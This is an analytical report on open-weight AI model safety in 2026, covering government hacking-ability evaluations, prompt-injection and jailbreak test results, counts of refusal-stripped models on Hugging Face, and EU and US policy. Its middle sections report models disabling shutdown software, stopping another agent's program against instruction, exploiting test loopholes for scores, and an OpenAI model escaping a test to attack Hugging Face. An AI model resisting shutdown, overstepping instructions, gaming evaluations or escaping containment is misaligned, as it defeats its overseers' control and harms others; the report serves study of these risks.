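In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, assesses both American and foreign models. It has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

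CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

GLM-5.2 seemed further behind three leading US models on a private test than on a public one. On the public test, which involved fixing software faults, it scored 75 per cent, while the US models scored between 81 and 90. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 42 per cent and the same three models scored between 61 and 80. A public test's problems may have been in a model's training data, so public scores can make the model look closer to the leaders than it is.

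CAISI tested the safeguards by running the weights on its own servers without added filters, much as an operator with no guard model would. It tested the US models with the filters their customers normally get. The results therefore compare what users of each model would encounter, rather than the quality of refusal training alone.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. In cybersecurity, it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks on turning software flaws into working attacks. Those tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and defenders do the same work. The model's safeguards seem to depend on harm being openly stated. Fu and colleagues found the same limitation when models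 had to infer an aim.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When software adapted the attacks to each model, hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking other open-weight models but fewer than hijacking the closed US models. This resistance matters to an operator whose agent reads other people's documents, because the attacker can't access the operator's copy of the weights.

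Open-weight models appear to have improved against such outsiders. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for US models. GLM-5.2 was not tested in exactly the same way, but its results suggest that better refusal training can help a willing operator considerably.

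CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking abilities. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The other is a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

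| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The US average for ExploitBench comes from The Decoder, a technology news site. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a slightly lower ExploitBench score of 21.4 per cent.

K3's score of 32 per cent reflects partial progress. The model did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

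In the network test, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. If K3's true success rate were one in ten, 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, but ten attempts are too few to establish that rate. Real networks are also harder to attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

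K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of attack. The published model's compliance with these tasks is already close to the worst case, so removing its refusals would change little. Further training might still make it more skilled. Such training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but that is a single result from an older and much smaller model, and the institutes did not test a modified K3.

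### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers often express the difference between open-weight and closed models as a lag. If the best closed model reached a score in January and an open-weight model reached it in June, the lag is five months. This is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after an ability appears in a service that its developer controls and before it appears in a model that nobody can withdraw.

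Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found a longer lag of eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's use of private tests could explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's estimates.

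AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. AISI warned that defenders were getting less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, and the open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder reported.

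Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave the most recent estimate on 16 October 2026, a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking, and listed GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the lag hasn't necessarily grown since July. The 2026 estimates range from about four to eight months.

If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model can remain six months behind them and still become capable of serious attacks, so the lag does not show how dangerous the model is. Most comparisons also use open-weight models as published, which leaves out anything a skilled group could add through further training.

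### Assessments from October to December 2026

Three tests of hacking ability from autumn 2026 suggest very different gaps between open-weight and closed models. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated operations that each required several dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, and did not refuse any of the offensive tasks. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 operations in separate evaluations.

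Open-weight models performed best in a November test by the Israeli company A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of several websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent. Five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did no better than GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's model cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models.

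In the third test, by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 per cent. The Russian technology site The Geek reported the results in *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

Much of the disagreement may come from how much help the models got in each test. A Security gave its models 100 leads to follow within a system of four agents, and the models in the Vals test followed multi-stage instructions. Irregular tested whether a model could coordinate the steps of an operation. Open-weight models may therefore be close to closed ones on well-defined tasks but further behind when they have to plan. If so, a person who can do the planning gets more from an open-weight model than the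 lag in months suggests.

Memorised material can also inflate the results. Another Irregular test involved finding flaws in public code. Code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that researchers examined. A Security avoided this problem by creating new websites for its test.

Other assessments examined how models behave when their operators want them to be safe. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the company's public API. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several of them. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests. This fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

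In a long-running task, however, the same model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique reported in November on a test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 by the safety organisation Concordia AI. The model was safer than its predecessor, but attempts to get round its protections exposed weaknesses, particularly in cybersecurity. The publication presents this as a concern for companies that host their own models.

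In December the company Gray Swan began publishing results from 17 tests of how models behave as agents. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was processing, and had up to 15 attempts, succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. However, Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of the scenarios in a test of whether models exploit loopholes to get a good score.

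A new chemistry test, DualChem, could help governments test how models handle requests whose purpose is unclear. Scale AI developed its 600 questions with CAISI and tried them on about 30 leading models. FedScoop reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be used for harm. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly in CAISI's hacking tasks, but the DualChem result is not specific to open-weight models.

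### Modified weights and long inputs

Several of these assessments included long agent tasks, but none reported how refusal rates changed as the input grew. Only two reported results for modified weights.

| Assessment | Modified weights | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama and Qwen | Yes | No, short questions |
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Yes | Agent tasks, but no comparison of lengths |
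| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | No | Tasks of up to 300 turns, but no comparison of lengths |
| UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 | No | Attempts of up to 100 million tokens, but no comparison of lengths |
| Irregular, GLM-5.3 | None reported | Multi-stage tasks, but no comparison reported |
| Fangcun AI, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No | Some long tasks, but no comparison reported |
| Concordia AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None reported | None reported |
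| A Security and Vals, several models | None reported | Agent tasks, but no comparison reported |
| Gray Swan, several models | None reported | Repeated attacks on agents, but no comparison reported |

The limit of 100 million tokens in the Kimi K3 test covers a whole attempt, made up of many steps. K3's context window holds a million tokens, so the model could not have read an input of 100 million tokens at once. The long tasks also provide little evidence about whether length weakens refusals, because GLM-5.2 and K3 helped with the attacks without refusing.

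Biology questions would make a better test, because GLM-5.2 refused some of them. CAISI already runs the published weights on its own servers. It could ask these questions alone and inside long documents, then repeat both tests on a copy with the safeguards removed. Operators could use the unmodified model's results to judge how far to rely on its refusals at each input length. The modified copy would show how much the model could help someone who had removed its safeguards.

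## Counts of modified models in circulation

Someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals rarely has to modify one, because others have already published thousands of modified copies. Most known copies are on Hugging Face. Several counts show how easy they are to get, but nobody knows how many people use them or what for. Evidence of harm from modified language models is limited.

### The published counts

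Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled as having had their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. The figure covers one popular removal method, and a research centre with US government support found that models made this way now outnumber those made by other methods.

In the same month, the developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and had downloaded those models 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. These are his own figures, and he has an obvious interest in the tool looking popular.

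*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports more than 6,500 modified models on Hugging Face in July 2026. This count includes three kinds of label, so it doesn't show that the total had grown by 500 since May.

The oldest and most detailed count is from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for terms that people use for models with weakened safeguards. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, from 1,303 accounts. His total is higher than the later ones because he searched for more terms, including "role-play".

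| Count | Date | What it covers | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Many labels, text-producing models only | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | One kind of label | Over 6,000 | Not given |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, by its developer's count | Over 3,500 | 13 million |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Three kinds of label | Over 6,500 | Not given |

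The counts overlap, so adding them together would count some models more than once. They are also small relative to the whole platform. The figure of 6,500 is about 0.2 per cent of the 3,192,960 models listed on Hugging Face's *Models* page in late October 2026. Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is only slightly higher than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Alibaba model at the time.

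How popular a modified model looks depends on what it is compared with. The same page showed 27,100 downloads for a modified version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, almost a quarter of the 117,000 for DeepSeek's own release. But a compressed copy from another account, with no label suggesting weaker safeguards, had 1.38 million.

### From downloads to users

One modified model can appear in the counts many times. People compress models to different sizes for different computers, and some accounts specialise in repackaging other people's work. If three accounts each publish the same modified model in four sizes, with a separate repository for each size, a search finds twelve repositories. The largest account in Sokhansanj's data had 1,593 repositories, 18.5 per cent of the total, and he thinks it probably belongs to one person.

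Searching by label can also turn up models that still have all their refusals, such as some made for role-play. It misses models whose makers removed the refusals without saying so, as well as private copies and most copies on other sites.

Downloads are an equally poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and software that starts a model on a fresh cloud server may download the files each time, so one company could add 1,000 downloads by doing this 1,000 times. Downloads can also undercount users, because one person could download a model once and share it with thousands of others. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 repositories.

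Some of the models also work badly. Sokhansanj gave 20 modified models and five unmodified ones 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as crime, disinformation and discrimination. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. The modified models' other responses included nonsense and technical errors as well as refusals. A partial answer counted as compliance, and the test didn't check whether answers were correct or useful.

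Most of the models he found were small enough to run on a home computer. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. Modified versions of much larger models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, have appeared since, though few people have the hardware to run them. The number of modified models could therefore stay the same while the most capable ones become far more dangerous.

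A harmful answer also matters less if the same information is easy to find elsewhere. The Financial Times and the security company Alice found that modified models would answer questions about chemical attacks and write code to steal credit card details. The published results don't compare these answers with what a person could find through a search engine or get from a closed model. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even when the usual safeguards were in place. To measure the added harm, researchers could give the same task to three similar groups, one using a modified model, one using a closed model and one using only a search engine, and compare how far each group got.

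### What is known about misuse

A person who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, so most evidence of misuse comes from what people write about themselves. NPR calls this evidence anecdotal and gives three examples:

- Several accounts on the social network X said they had used modified models to produce pornography.
- Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit.
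- A user of a cybercrime forum wanted to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a removal tool. Alice found this exchange.

The first example may involve nothing illegal. The second is an unverified boast that doesn't identify the model. The third shows that at least one person on a criminal forum knew about the tool, though not that anyone used it in a crime. Together they make it likely that some people with harmful aims have tried modified models, but none shows that a modified language model helped to complete a serious crime.

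Stokel-Walker argues that the danger is more than hypothetical, and cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. These results are good evidence of what a modified copy could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has used one to cause harm.

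The evidence is stronger for image tools because it comes from real attempts to make harmful material rather than from forum posts. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study in which the non-profit AI Forensics set up a fake image-editing tool on Hugging Face and recorded what people asked for, without producing any images. The tool received 1,081 requests in a week, of which 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 per cent targeted a minor.

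However, the study can't be used as evidence about language models. Making a fake nude image takes one request, while a cyberattack or a weapon takes many further steps that a model may not be able to help with. Users also didn't have to remove the image tools' safeguards. AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most popular tools, unmodified, would undress a person in a picture.

The best-known AI attack of 2026 did not involve a modified open-weight model either. When Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion into its systems, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open one. Willison (2026), a software developer, explains on his blog that the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test with its safeguards switched off.

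The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare, because fraudulent emails and malware usually contain no sign of which model produced them. Better evidence would have to come from court records and seized devices, where police might find a modified model, and it would probably appear long after the crimes.

### Legitimate uses

Security researchers can use models without refusals to write test attacks and study malware, work that an ordinary model may decline. NPR's interviewees say police could also use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Some people simply want a model that doesn't refuse innocent requests, as users often complain closed chatbots do. The toolmaker also objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He compares AI models to search engines, but unlike a search engine, a model can write a working program and encourage its user. A researcher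 at the government-supported centre found this encouragement more worrying than the information, because it could draw in an isolated person.

Researchers also need such models to study refusals. Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request. Such research depends on comparing how a model behaves with and without refusals, as did OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host modified models. A laboratory can make its own copy and keep it private, so the research doesn't by itself require thousands of public copies.

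The July intrusion is the clearest case of a defender needing a model that would not refuse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted to use AI agents to work out what had happened. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

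Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company.

GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's official release, with its refusal training in place, so the case is stronger evidence for publishing weights than for removing refusals. It also fits CAISI's finding that the model refused openly malicious requests but not long security tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Hugging Face has a reason to publicise the episode because its business depends on open models, but it wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before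 an attack.

The investigation also shows a problem with safeguards for long inputs. Chunked detection would have flagged the log even if the guard model made no mistakes, and blocking it would have stopped the work.

### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. This wording appears in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of an archive of company policies. The platform can remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face also reserves the right to act against other kinds of content if developments in AI create new risks.

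None of the clauses in the archive bans a model just for lacking refusals. Whether the ban on hacking tools covers a modified model depends on what "designed to" means. A model that answers every question will also answer questions about malware, but its maker may not have designed it for that. If the platform judges purpose by the name and description, it could treat two repositories with identical weights differently because one uploader was more candid.

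The case in Transformer's article suggests this may be happening. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still had an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the platform, along with another modified GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting certain conditions. The uploader claimed that this remaining GLM-5.3 model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

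Other accounts, however, continued to offer models that they advertised for cyberattacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by producing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have acted on a complaint about that model alone, or it may have a rule that it hasn't explained.

Hugging Face's record on image tools is similar, though its policy there is much clearer because it forbids sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the platform had removed some tools after earlier press investigations, but that many others remained and most of the uploaders still had accounts. ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, in reply to AI Forensics, promised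 to fix any gaps but rejected the claim that it lacked moderation across the platform, and said that the study's methods produced many false positives.

The code-sharing site GitHub has a more permissive rule for security tools. It allows material that both attackers and defenders can use, assumes good intentions, and restricts such material only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. This makes its decisions easier to predict, but also lets a tool for removing safeguards stay online until somebody shows serious harm.

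### What removal from one platform achieves

If a platform removes a modified model, anyone who has a copy can upload it again. The official weights also stay online, so someone can make a new modified copy. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The toolmaker is working to keep his tool available in case platforms start removing modified models.

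Removing modified models from circulation can still hinder people with less skill or determination. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering modified models to everyone. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts supplied 85.8 per cent of the downloads he could track. Closing those accounts would disrupt most of these downloads for a while, though nobody has measured how quickly users would find another source.

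Other sources are currently less convenient. Sokhansanj describes rival sites as far less widely used, and in October 2025 he found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter. Large models are also harder to distribute. At four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which almost any file-sharing service can handle, while GLM-5.3 takes up nearly 380 gigabytes. To get the most effect from a limited number of removals, a platform could start with the largest models, which are also the most likely to add to what criminals can already do.

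If the platform removed models because of their labels, many uploaders would probably stop using those labels, and a fall in the number of labelled models would be weak evidence that the stricter enforcement had worked. The platform would have to test the models directly, for instance by giving each new upload a fixed set of harmful requests and comparing its refusals with the original model's.

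## Laws and proposals for open-weight safeguards

The European Union has detailed rules for open-weight models, and most of these rules apply to the original developer. Someone who removes a model's refusals usually takes on none of the developer's duties. In the United States, the debate in 2026 was mainly about whether to restrict open weights at all. None of the laws, codes and licences discussed here explicitly requires a developer to test refusals at the input lengths it advertises.

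### The EU exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Offering the model as a free download counts as putting it on the market, even if the developer is based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission, which enforces these duties, interprets them. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

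Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The exemption doesn't lower any standard for refusals, because the Act sets none for ordinary general-purpose models, open or closed.

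The guidelines, which the news site PPC Land (2025) reproduced in full, set strict conditions for the exemption. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require companies with many users to get separate permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama 3.1 would probably not be exempt.

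Developers may verify people's identity before a download without losing the exemption, and the licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. But the licence must also allow redistribution, so a verified user can pass the weights to anyone. A ban on using the model to build weapons would easily fit the guidelines, but a ban on removing its refusals would be harder to reconcile with the right to modify the model.

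The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. Whether or not the weights are public, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can seek an exception by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned safety measures as grounds. This rule is sensible for open-weight models because people can easily remove refusals.

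The number of developers this covers could change. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code expected in 2025 that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Raising it would spare developers of less advanced models some unnecessary work, but it would also release some open-weight developers from any duty to assess how their models could be misused.

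Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and to require them to recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall could end official downloads and hosted services in the EU, but existing copies would keep working. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

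### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission considers a person who modifies a model to be the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses a threshold of one third of the computation that went into training the original model. A common estimate of training computation is

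FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. Someone who modifies that model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP, which would mean training it on about 17 trillion more tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens when they tried to restore biological knowledge to their filtered models. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/55,000 of the threshold for becoming a provider.

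If the person modifying the model can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for all others. In the example, the lower threshold would still allow about 5.6 trillion tokens of further training.

The compute used to modify a model is therefore a poor indicator of whether its safeguards have survived. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals while using far less compute than the one-third threshold. One could argue that such a change still makes the person responsible a provider, because it significantly alters the model's systemic risk and the compute figure is only indicative. The Commission's FAQ gives this argument little support, since it describes the threshold as the specific condition for becoming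 a provider. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The high threshold protects honest operators. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, which would be a heavy burden for a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its notes. A low threshold would impose this burden on thousands of such operators, and an anonymous person who uploads a model without refusals would probably ignore the requirement. The hospital may still have duties under other parts of the Act, which apply to finished AI systems rather than the models inside them.

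### Whether developers must plan for later changes

The Commission makes those who make large changes to a model responsible for their own versions because it believes the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of some smaller changes and should take them into account. The removal of refusals is among the easiest changes to foresee, as it has happened to many popular open-weight models.

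Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets its legal duties. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting a systemic-risk model on the market. The code's introductory principles extend this assessment to the software around the model and the computing power available to people running it, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. They also recognise the importance of working with people who modify the model.

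One of the code's appendices covers elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these methods must match what people trying to misuse the model could do, such as fine-tuning it. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) states that independent evaluators should also get access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. The code's measure on safety mitigations also calls for mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks.

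A signatory that tested its open-weight model only with the refusals intact would struggle to justify this under the code. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is close to what these provisions seem to require. However, the provisions don't specify how extensive the simulated attack must be. A developer could choose a short attack that its safeguard happens to survive, and Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to such a test can reverse its result. A useful standard would specify the amount of fine-tuning, the number of repeated attempts and how much ability the model can lose before the attack no longer counts as successful.

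The code also gives examples of safety measures to consider, including fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in phases, starting with registered API users, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. An example framework by the research organisation METR (2025) also lists training data filtering. Filtering and phased access are the more important measures for a developer that plans to publish weights, because filtering works in every copy of the model and phased access delays the release of copies.

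The timing of the EU rules is awkward for phased access. A model reaches the market when the provider first makes it available, including through an API. If a developer offers a hosted preview and publishes the weights a month later, it must complete the main assessment before the preview, when nobody outside can modify the model. The code also requires lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, and a change in who has access can be one of them. A developer could therefore schedule a test of modified versions just before it publishes the weights, using what it learned from the preview.

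### The United States, Britain and China

The US government considered restricting open weights before the current models existed. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

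By 2026 some members of Congress were more worried. In late April, a government-supported research centre showed House lawmakers models modified so that they no longer refuse requests, WXXI News reported. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he found it frightening how easy such software was to get. The WXXI report mentions no bill on modified models. In July, after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, lawmakers proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

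A kill switch is practical for a model that runs on its developer's servers, like the one that carried out the attack. In an open-weight model, the person running the copy could remove the switch, as they could other safeguards. A law requiring a reliable kill switch in every model would therefore in effect prohibit open weights. If the law accepted switches that users could remove, it would have little effect on models running outside the developer's own service.

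The Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that US officials accused these companies of stealing American research through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. These sanctions would punish companies for how they trained their models, regardless of whether the models had good safeguards.

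State laws apply to some open-weight developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no exemption for open weights. Developers of such models must publish safety information when they release a new one, and those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach, and both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Their compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer could have to assess systemic risks under EU law but have no duties under either state law.

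Britain tests advanced models but has no comparable law. The people who led the drafting of the EU code noted in 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had no regulation to enforce. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers threats to AI systems, such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in the material a model reads. An operator could use it to protect an agent that handles other people's documents, but it isn't meant for deciding whether to publish weights.

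China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese company's chatbot therefore has to meet content rules that don't apply when the model's weights are run on a server in another country. This matters because several of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

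### The dispute over prohibition

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a public dispute over possible US restrictions. On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to the commerce secretary and the president's science adviser to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a joint letter. It started with 25 signatories and soon had 77, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). By the time Microsoft closed the list, more than 270 had signed, including Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

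The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories argue that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's faults and a breach or failure at one company would affect everyone who depends on it. They want protections to be "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

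Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is good evidence for the argument about defenders, since closed services blocked the work and the investigators used an open-weight model instead. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker, because programmers can often correct faulty lines of code, but a researcher who finds that a model's refusals fail may have no comparable repair to offer. Even if one existed, nobody could make the holders of old copies install it. Waiting for demonstrated harm has a similar problem, because by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

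Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July, after some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

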